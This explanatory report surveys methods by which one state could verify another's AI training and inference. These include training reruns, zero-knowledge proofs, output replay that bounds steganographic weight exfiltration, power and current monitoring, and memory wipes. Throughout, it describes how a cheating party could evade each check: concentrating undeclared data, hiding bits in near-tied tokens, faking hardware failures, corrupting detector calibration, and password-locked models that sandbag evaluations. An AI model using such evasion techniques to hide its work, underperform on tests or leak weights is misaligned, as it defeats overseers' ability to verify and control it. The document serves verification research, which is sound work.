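### How small an omission escapes

Rerunning works well if B picks a segment that contains undeclared data. If A spreads this data evenly over the run, almost any segment will do, but the weight changes all rise together, so B sees no jump that would point to a particular segment. B therefore has to include some random segments.

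A is less likely to be caught if it concentrates the extra data in a few segments. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, gives the example of a run of 2,500 segments. If A alters 5 of them and B checks 50 at random, A escapes detection about 90 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, B would have to rerun about 1,130 segments, or 45 percent of the training.

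Berghoff also noticed that A can lie about the length of a segment. A segment that A declares as 1,000 steps could have contained 10,000, with all the forbidden data inside. Such a segment should show up as a large change in the weights. A could alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out, but then there would be more altered segments for B to find by chance.

A could also remove as many declared documents from a segment as it adds undeclared ones, so that the amount of training looks normal. That hides the jump in the weights, but λ rises because A has skipped part of the list. The λ test can therefore catch a swap that the weight test misses, provided the swap is large enough to raise λ noticeably. Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added within a few segments.

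A small share of a very large run can still be a lot of text. If A divides its 10 trillion tokens into 2,500 segments, each one holds 4 billion. Adding 1 percent to one segment means training on 40 million undeclared tokens, or about 400 books of 100,000 tokens each. This is a smaller share than Choi and colleagues tested, so the jump in the weights may be too small to see. If B reruns 50 segments at random, it has a 2 percent chance of including the altered one. Four hundred books' worth of unpublished weapons research might matter to the model, even though the same amount of general chemistry would hardly make a difference after 10 trillion tokens.

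### Suspected documents

B can find undeclared data more easily if it knows what to look for. If it suspects that A used a particular set of documents, it can bring them and measure the model's loss on them. This method, called a membership test, tests whether a given text was in the training data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would let B do part of this without access to the model. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses sequences of text, then supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the committed model's loss on them. For the operations that the benchmarks covered, generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

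The scheme certifies properties of the finished model and deliberately leaves out how it was produced. B could still use the scheme to compare the model's loss on suspected documents with its loss on similar ones that A cannot have had. A clear difference would be a reason to investigate, but not proof, since the declared data might quote or paraphrase the same material. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the documents were not used, because a document's effect on the loss fades as training continues. A's intermediate checkpoints are therefore better evidence than the final model, if A has to hand them over. An example rule in Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would help, because it requires developers to commit all checkpoints, and the training data between them, to at least one independent body.

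### Exact reruns

The tolerance for rounding errors lets A hide some deviations from the declared training. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and over a long run the differences grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way of settling disputes that rounding also hampers. If A and an auditor both run the entire training and get different models, they can compare their weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. About 20 comparisons are enough to find the first differing step among a million. But if rounding alone makes the two runs differ, the search ends at a harmless discrepancy.

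Newer work suggests that computations can be repeated exactly without slowing them much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can exactly predict and reproduce the chips' rounding when they run finished models. For training, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing the chips to work in a fixed order added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the time taken, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators. One common way of splitting a larger model across chips is still a problem, because the available fixed-order settings reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent.

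If B could repeat the training exactly, it could check the result by comparing hashes of the weights. A single undeclared document in a rerun segment would almost certainly change the weights and therefore their hash, so A could no longer hide an addition by keeping it small. A could still avoid detection if B didn't rerun the segments that contained undeclared data.

B also needs machines that can repeat A's work, which is a problem if A uses its own chip designs. Choi and colleagues suggest that B could ask A to rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. If A saves one every 10 steps instead of every 1,000, B can repeat the tests on these shorter segments and rerun only a few of them.

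*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, collects further conditions that a transcript might have to meet. For instance, each checkpoint's performance should fit the usual relation between performance and the amount of training. A might also have to show that intermediate values inside the model are reproducible, or that certain results existed before a certain time. If B separately accounts for A's computing, A has no large hidden reserve of computing power to use to forge a transcript, which restores the assumption that proof-of-learning relied on. Baker and colleagues think any new attack would face many such obstacles, but they note that experiments have been limited and that nobody knows which combination of conditions is enough.

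The largest gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones. The model generates much of its own training data during this process, so A can't hash the data and fix their order before training starts, and the seed method doesn't apply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to what the most advanced models can do, which makes the gap more serious than it looked in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that A did not generate the data in a way that would help a forger, but this is more a research aim than a method.

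### Proving the training without showing it

All the methods so far require A to open its data, code and checkpoints, even if only inside a protected room. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger, which is a hash chain of commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final model. The ledger reveals less, but it does not show that the training took place as recorded.

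A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that and keep the data secret. The obstacle has been the overhead, which Baker's group put at about 500,000 times the original training, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Earlier systems have proved parts of training, such as a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 250 seconds to prove. These systems also convert the model to simpler arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

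Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only samples of the real calculation. Before training, A publishes hashes of its data, of its starting weights and of a private description of the training procedure. During training, A's chips hash intermediate results at every step, and taps on the cables between machines hash the traffic. Without the taps, A could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. An auditor then picks a step and some random entries in it, and A proves that those entries follow from the committed data and weights. If at least 1 percent of the entries in a step are wrong, the chance that checking 4,605 of them misses the error is about 1 in 10²⁰.

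That figure applies only to the results the auditor checks. If A used undeclared data in 10 steps out of a million and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the chance of sampling any of those 10 is 1 percent, however strong each proof is.

The team estimates that the scheme, which nobody has built, would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a large training run and could be ready for a first deployment in about 36 months. The design has thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, which nobody has yet done with this approach for a model with even a million parameters. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their parts for each token, which include many of today's largest. FAR.AI's report on a verification workshop, *AViD Workshop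 2026* (2026), describes faster progress on proofs for running models. It calls current confidential computing, the main hardware alternative, generally impractical for training the largest models.

Proofs also differ in what they prove about the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to a dataset that an authority has approved, so a hospital, for example, could confirm that its model was trained on approved records. But B couldn't tell from this proof whether the model was also trained on other data. A proof also can't make a misleading description of the data true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

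### Abilities hidden by the training code

Even a complete and truthful list of data may not reveal what A has built. Suppose every document is on the list, but A's training program adds a secret password to the biology texts as it loads them. The program also trains the model to answer biology questions badly whenever the password is missing. When B reruns a segment with the declared code, the result matches A's checkpoint exactly, and the transcript passes every test because it is true. The model still fails B's biology exam, as A intended, because B's questions don't include the password.

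Researchers have built such models on purpose. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* describes models trained on five tasks, including programming and mathematics, to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good worked examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. B could train A's model in the same way inside the evaluation environment. But this method doesn't measure what the model could do with added tools or after a very large amount of further training.

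B can also examine the code. Baker and colleagues propose requiring A to split it into three standard parts, which compute the loss, work out the adjustments to the weights, and apply them. Each part receives only the data it needs. B can then replace the second part with its own version, which it knows is correct, and check whether the results agree. This blocks crude tricks such as code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, and leaves B much less code to suspect. B could also require A to commit to the text exactly as the model receives it. A password added by the loading program would then appear in the declared data, where a search for oddly frequent strings might find it.

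B can also run small training experiments. It trains one small model on harmless data using A's declared code, and another on the same data using its own plain version of the method. If A's code does only what A claims, the two models should behave alike. Baker and colleagues list the general idea, that replacing one component should have the expected effect, but do not test it. These experiments could miss hidden code that stays inactive unless the model is large or the data include certain subjects, so B would have to vary them and read the code for such conditions.

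A code registry would at least stop A from changing its program between the inspection and the training run. A would commit to the code beforehand, and B would check that reruns use the registered version. The closest existing practice comes from commercial software security. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that tie a model file to the exact versions of its data, training scripts, settings and software libraries. A signature shows who made a statement and which file it belongs to, but A can still sign a harmful script. A registry is more useful if many training runs share the same code, because B can then study that code more closely. Automated proofs can help B check parts of it. *TrainVerify* (2025) checks that splitting a training job across many machines leaves the calculation equivalent to the original, which rules out a large class of errors but not a password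 in the original program.

Testing finished models is currently further along than verifying how they were trained. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reply recommends starting with checks on how A runs its models and relying on audits of the finished models until training verification is ready. But if B audits a model by training it further to bring out a hidden ability to design pathogens, B needs good examples of pathogen design, which both states will be reluctant to bring into a shared facility.

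## Recomputing outputs to find undeclared work

B can check how A runs its finished models more easily than how A trained them, because it can recompute a single answer without repeating weeks of training. This check can also expose work that A never declared. If A runs an unregistered model on some of its accelerators, for most purposes the results have to leave the site, and everything that leaves passes through a network tap. B can use the recorded inputs and the declared model to work out what each outgoing message should be. When only one message is possible, there is no room for hidden results, but when several are possible, A can hide information in its choice among them. The amount of information B can't predict is therefore an upper limit on how much the undeclared work could have sent out.

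*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a complete verification scheme based on this idea. The Prover isolates its machines so that all their traffic passes through the Verifier's interlock, a device that records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The Verifier occasionally picks a random output, and the Prover must show that running an allowed computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. The Prover can recompute the output inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, the Verifier can recompute it inside an enclosure that the Prover controls, or the Prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The scheme is still a design, with a sketch of how to build a prototype.

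Because the scheme measures how good the prediction is, it still gives B a useful limit when the recomputation is imperfect.

### Counting hidden capacity in bits

A language model generates text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. If B couldn't tell which token A should have sent, A could send any of them, and each choice could carry log₂ 151,936, or about 17, bits of hidden data. If B's recomputation leaves two possible tokens, the choice can carry only one bit, and if it leaves one, A can't hide any data in that token.

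When B's prediction gives the token that A sent a probability p, that token counts as

unexplained bits = log₂(1/p)

A token with a probability of 0.5 counts as 1 bit, one with 0.99 as about 0.014 bits, and one with 0.001 as about 10 bits. B adds up the bits over the whole answer and rejects it if the total exceeds a limit S. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so at most 2ˢ answers can have a probability of 2⁻ˢ or more. A can therefore choose among at most 2ˢ acceptable answers, so its choice carries at most S bits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove a limit of this kind in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

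The random draw would make the limit too loose. Say the model gives "big" a probability of 50 percent and "large" and "huge" 25 percent each. A could choose between them according to a secret message and still use each word as often as the model would. A could hide an average of 1.5 bits in each such choice, and B couldn't detect it by counting words. But computers draw with pseudorandom numbers, which a starting number, called the seed, fully determines. If A records the seed, B can repeat the draw, which should leave only one possible word.

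A must not choose the seed itself, because it could then try many seeds and send whichever answer carried its message. The two states could use a coin-flip protocol to generate the seeds jointly, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest for encryption keys.

The same paper assumes a busy accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second. At A's site, that comes to about 34 trillion tokens a day, or 2,000 tokens for each of the 17 billion requests. The table scales the hidden capacity of one token up to the whole site.

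| Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits per answer | Hidden data per day | Time to send a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (no check) | 34,000 | 72 terabytes | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.3 terabytes | 5.6 hours |
| 0.1 | 200 | 425 gigabytes | 2.4 days |
| 0.01 | 20 | 43 gigabytes | 24 days |
| 0.001 | 2 | 4.3 gigabytes | 235 days |

These figures assume that A hides data in every answer. If A instead filled a small share of answers completely, at 17 bits per token, it would need about 235 million of them to send a terabyte. With 3,000 random checks a day, B would check about 40 of these answers whether A sent them all in one day or spread them over 100 days, since B would make 100 times as many checks over the longer period. A is safer hiding so little in every answer that B can't tell it apart from honest variation. How much A can send this way depends on how precisely B can repeat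 A's computation.

### Why the same computation gives different answers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large Qwen model the same input 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token rather than sampling at random.

The cause is the same rounding that hampers reruns of training. A chip that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If the chip added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but each token takes billions of such operations.

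The order of the additions depends on how the software divides up the work. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the best way to divide the work changes with the batch size, which depends on how many customers are waiting. Different software versions also divide the work differently, and each generation of chips has its own fixed order built into its circuits. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that turn texts into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed the results by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision and one ten-thousandth at 16-bit.

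Such differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. Then a tiny change can reverse their order, and because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may also change.

### Tests that tolerate rounding

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by having B feed A's request and answer into the model together instead of generating the answer again. B gets the model's prediction for every position at once, so one mismatch doesn't affect the positions after it. This is also typically three to five times faster than generating the answer.

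At each position, the model gives every token a score. The sampling software adds a random number derived from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If B computes a total of 5.301 for "river" and 5.299 for "stream", but A sent "stream", rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If the total for "stream" were 2.3, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation. The average gap over many tokens shows how far A departed from the declared computation.

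The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on two types of Nvidia chip, the H200 and the A100, and collected about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. With the same seed, over 98 percent of tokens matched. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test needed no more than 300 tokens to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

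The test was weaker when B's equipment differed from A's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the team used honest runs on both types of chip to define normal variation. The test missed a small change in the randomness setting and a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1 percent of the time. It detected both when the equipment matched. The team did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens that the large one checks.

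Rinberg and colleagues use the same comparison to limit how much data can be hidden in a model's answers. They consider a thief who takes over a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. In a summary for general readers, they explain that Anthropic already limits how much data can leave its servers, but a company can't easily restrict the text its customers ask for.

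Under the test, a token is safe if the model and the seed make it plausible. Otherwise it is suspicious if it is among the model's top eight choices, and dangerous if it isn't. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while a dangerous one can carry the full 17. The number of bits a safe token can carry depends on how many alternatives are plausible. It is usually zero, because rounding left more than one possibility for only about 2 percent of tokens.

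The experiments covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test cut the hidden capacity to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, which Cankaya and colleagues convert to about 0.1 bits per token. The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. The difference matters to B because, if the rate applies to single tokens, 3,000 checks of 2,000 tokens each would produce about 60,000 false alarms a day at 1 percent and 600 at 0.01 percent.

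For a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day, the reduction would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to over 200. At A's much larger site, the model could be stolen in under three days at the same 0.1 bits per token. That figure assumes the worst case, in which A controls every answer and uses all the capacity that the test leaves open. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest hidden channel left in their design.

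Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built working leaks and tried to detect them. Even without a leak, replays of their four models differed from the original outputs on 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens, and 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one difference. When they used the classification by Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous, they got a false alarm in nearly every honest series of 250 answers.

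Their own test combines evidence from many answers into a score that starts at 1. After each answer, the test multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding rarely causes, and by a factor below 1 if it doesn't. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. However long B keeps watching, the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below 1 percent.

This test caught every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can deviate only where two tokens are almost tied, and such leaks were harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B the test always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never detected one of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. State A would know its own seeds, and at its site a leak of 0.03 bits per token would carry about 130 gigabytes a day, or a terabyte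 in about eight days.

The 1 percent guarantee also requires later traffic to resemble the honest answers that B used for calibration. A would have to supply those answers, and the noisier they are, the more A can hide afterwards.

### Exact replay

A different approach is to reproduce the rounding. In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published experiments by Cankaya with unmodified versions of two popular programs for running models. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so A would have to log only one extra whole number per step.

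The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software let parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished. The result depended on how many other requests were in the batch, but never on their contents. *Signed but Steerable*, however, found one compressed format in which the contents changed results by up to 0.03, so for such formats A would have to record whole batches.

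B doesn't need A's chips to replay the work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia chips, the A100, H100, L40 and L40S. Language models alternate between feed-forward and attention blocks. For a feed-forward block of Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program matched all four chips exactly. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens of text, none of 71 million intermediate values differed.

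The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token. However, repeated runs of several such models on real chips matched exactly, and Cankaya found no operation in one model's code that the program couldn't already imitate.

Imitating chips in software is slow, but B needs few samples. Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The basic arithmetic would take about three server processors, and imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. B would then have a 96 percent chance of detecting violations that make up 0.1 percent of the records.

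However, all 3,200 texts in the estimate come from only 50 batches. If A's forbidden work fills whole batches, B has in effect made 50 random draws, and its chance of detecting the work drops to about 5 percent. B should therefore take each text from a different batch.

If exact replay works, a single wrong token clearly fails the check, and the 0.1 bits per token shrink towards zero. A could still hide data by faking hardware failures and choosing where each one cuts off an answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day at a site of this size. The same number of faked failures, at up to 13 bits each, could carry about one kilobit a day. A terabyte would take millions of years at that rate, but a kilobit is enough for a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question that a hidden model spent weeks on.

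Exact rounding can also expose work that never leaves the site. If A declares a batch of 32 requests but secretly runs a 33rd alongside them, the 32 declared answers may round differently. This trace is unreliable because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens.

Some newer software is batch-invariant, meaning it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes replay simpler but removes the trace. MIRI's paper suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever B needs to check.

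### The burden on honest work

In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one reader objected that exact replay is much more demanding than Cankaya's draft implies. Every part of the system must behave predictably, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and all custom software. A single unpredictable component breaks the replay, and any software update can break it too. These requirements would be equally burdensome for honest and forbidden work, so companies would have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored machines.

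Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already the norm for inference (running finished models), as long as the conditions stay the same. Developers also want repeatability themselves because it makes training more stable. B needs to know the order of the additions, which reveals very few of A's trade secrets. The reader conceded the point for inference.

The slowdown depends on the method. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, lost about 20 percent of throughput with its batch-invariant software, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. Logging the batch size slows the system very little.

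But Cankaya's reply still leaves work for both sides. In the MIRI experiments, a major update to Nvidia's libraries changed values inside the model by 1 to 5 percent, so A would have to keep every old library version for as long as B can issue challenges. A would also have to bring its custom software into the evaluation environment, and B would need a new imitation for each type of chip that it can't obtain. B can skip the replay for some computations. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can quickly check the results of cryptocurrency mining without repeating the computation.

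### Why training is harder

The same reader did not accept that the reply applied to training, because some standard software for backpropagation, a step in training, adds numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek uses alternatives that add them in a predictable order.

Better software won't remove the other obstacles to recomputing training, however. An answer to a customer depends only on the request and the finished model, whereas each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. B can't check a random step unless A saved the weights shortly before it. The chips in a training run also exchange huge amounts of data, so the monitored area has to contain the whole run or B has to tap the fast internal links. The main output of training is the model itself, which B can't predict without repeating the entire run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About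 AI Development* (2025) rates the alternative, rerunning a few segments, as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

If the agreement forbids large-scale training at a site, B only needs to know that none is taking place. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, also from ICML 2026, argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be. The name suggests work that divides into separate parts. In inference, one customer's answer doesn't depend on another's, whereas training has to combine results from all the chips. The paper includes protocols for checking whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized that aim to keep the developer's information confidential.

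### Tools, links between sites and forbidden uses

Many AI systems search the web or run programs while working on a request. If a tap recorded a web page on its way in, B can use the recorded copy in the replay. But if a program's result depends on a clock or another machine, B can't reproduce it unless A recorded those inputs too.

The site also sends out logs, administrators' sessions and readings such as chip temperatures. Cankaya's draft leaves open how much of this traffic A could realistically explain. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the agreement limit readings that nobody can recompute. They do not limit what A can hide in incoming requests, so A could still send instructions to a secret job. Replay would restrict only what the job sends back.

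Links between sites cause a similar problem. If a model runs across two of A's data centres, each centre's output depends on data from the other, and B can't predict either output without a record of the traffic between them. Cankaya's draft treats each site separately and requires a full explanation of its traffic. In the discussion, Cankaya suggested that clusters will soon be so large that developers probably won't need to train across several sites.

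Replay also can't detect a registered model doing something forbidden. Suppose the agreement bans covert influence campaigns, and A's propaganda office asks a registered model for 10,000 fake comments. The replay will match, because the registered model wrote them. It will also match if A trained a registered model to reveal its own weights in its answers, a case that Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude from their defence.

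Cankaya's draft calls forbidden use of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect. It proposes that AI inspectors read the sampled texts inside the evaluation environment. Two readers expected these inspectors to raise many false alarms. A cheating Prover could then keep its violations at a level where they look like false alarms, until the Verifier stops taking the inspectors seriously.

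## Accounting for chips, power, memory and people

Replay can't detect a hidden job that sends nothing out of State A's site, because there is no output to check. But the job still uses accelerators, electricity, memory and staff, all of which State B can count. If A's declared work accounts for only part of what the site used, A's record is incomplete.

### Capacity minus declared work

Baker and colleagues call this calculation compute accounting. In its simplest form,

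unexplained computing = capacity of the site − computing that the declared work needed

B can measure capacity in chip-hours. A's 200,000 accelerators provide 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Electricity meters on the servers' power supplies show which machines were running. B learns from replay how many operations the declared work took. To convert operations into chip-hours, B needs the utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches on useful work. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and training runs commonly reach about 50 percent.

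Suppose each accelerator can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and A's declared work for the month adds up to 2.07 × 10²⁶ operations. A says its chips ran at 40 percent utilisation, which would mean this work filled the whole month. If the same work could have run at 44 percent, it needed only 91 percent of the chip-hours. The remaining 9 percent equals about 18,000 accelerators running all month. The table shows how much hidden work A could do in that time. For comparison, a 2023 US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

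| Utilisation A could really reach | Spare accelerators | Hidden operations per month | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 9,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 months |
| 44% | 18,200 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 40,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 months |
| 60% | 66,700 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 month |

B can protect itself by assuming a high utilisation, but this penalises an honest Prover with slower software. If B assumes 50 percent and A really reached only 40, A has to explain 40,000 accelerators even though it broke no rules. A may also have a good reason for low utilisation, such as answering customers faster. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, though B would then be giving technology to a rival.

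Training adds another uncertainty. Training programs often compute intermediate results twice to save memory, so the chips do more operations than the model requires. A prover could exaggerate how often this happens. The agreement could cap the repetition, but a strict cap would make honest training less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat work this way, so it's easier to account for.

Cankaya and colleagues argue similarly that enough verified work leaves a cluster no time or spare computing for hidden jobs. The argument depends on how well B can estimate the time the verified work needed. Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That tolerance becomes riskier over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

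### How much work a power meter can rule out

Electricity use offers a second estimate, since every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a perfectly accurate power meter would still leave possible. Their model divides the energy used in a given period into three parts:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

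B knows the total and, from replay, the number of declared operations. A controls everything else. The team measured how far A could vary the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this range came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit. The values themselves changed the energy used by a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

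If B confirms that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. B still has to accept a reading at the top of this range as honest. If A's declared work used only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the remaining 1.09 is enough for two hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each, the lowest energy measured. A could also gain some energy from the overhead, which varied by about 41 watts depending on the chip's idle state.

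The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The worst case for B occurs when declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. Up to 1.16 machines' worth of work could then stay hidden, where one machine is the most work the chip could do in that period in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This upper limit assumes that every resource requirement takes its best value for A at once, which may be impossible. The team also built a real schedule that hid 0.41 machines' worth of work while using no more energy than an honest run. The true maximum for this chip lies between the two figures, so a power meter alone is a weak check.

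Further knowledge or assumptions lower the upper limit. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Hidden work still possible, in machines |
|---|---|
| B has confirmed the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| B has rerun the declared work at the same clock speed and measured its energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested language-model blocks | 0.071 |
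| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing A's clock speed, and no method for measuring it is ready to deploy. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick it up, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future work. The third row assumes something about what A would want to run. The assumption is reasonable for a hidden language model, since the operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful. But B can't confirm it from the meter.

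The team offers no formula for whole data centres, because A could choose how to spread the work over its chips. If the single-chip figures applied to A's site, 0.41 machines per chip would mean 82,000 accelerators, and 0.059 would mean about 11,800 running at full theoretical speed. Even the smaller figure is more hidden computing than the 44 percent row of the utilisation table allows.

### Recognising declared work by its electric current

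B can also use electrical measurements to recognise the kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector learned what the current looked like during declared work, when one small model was reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. It then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different.

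The detector needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, typically within three seconds. Two earlier detectors, which had learned to recognise training itself, were 97 and 98 percent accurate on ordinary work but caught only about half of the hidden training under some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had worked best against the earlier detectors, or an operator who adapts to the new one.

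One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time. At the same rate, A's 200,000 accelerators would set off about 23,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing set it off too, so A would have to declare every kind of work at the site, and B would have to record it.

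The recordings of declared work are the weakest point, because B makes them on A's chips. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the training in one disguised run. It raised no more alarms on declared work than before, so B would have had no sign that anything was wrong. B could test the detector by running known training on the chip, but the corrupted detector still flagged undisguised training, so the test has to resemble the hidden work that B is worried about.

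These readings can also expose A's secrets, so B can't simply collect them all.

### Filling the memory

A hidden job also needs memory for its model and data. In a memory challenge, B asks a machine for the contents of a randomly chosen part of its memory and times the answer. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a server's main memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and even a very fast disk takes about 3. If A had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden job, its answer would therefore arrive late. However, Cankaya, who wrote the draft paper, knows of no demonstration that distinguishes one server's memory from another's over a network.

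In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) propose a version that lets normal work continue. B stores a block of random data in an accelerator's memory and sends a new number at unpredictable times. The chip has to combine this number with the stored data in a calculation that reads from scattered parts of the block. The calculation is much slower if the data are elsewhere. The team also tested timed puzzles on a small Nvidia chip. Solving them took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and longer still with a larger model.

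Monfared and colleagues describe such measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. Their method can detect when an answer comes from a different type of chip, but they accept answers from another chip of the same type. State B could not accept those answers, because State A has many identical chips and could set some aside to answer challenges.

B can get stronger evidence by filling all of A's memory with random data. Random data can't be compressed, so if A can quickly return the data from any position B asks for, it has no room for anything else. If A kept 1 percent of the memory free for a hidden job, 300 random questions would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it, as with random checks of A's records. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before, so the procedure is called a memory wipe. After a full wipe, A would have to bring a hidden model back in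 past a network tap. Cankaya's draft lists a project called "Computational accounting", not yet published, that fills all the working memory in this way.

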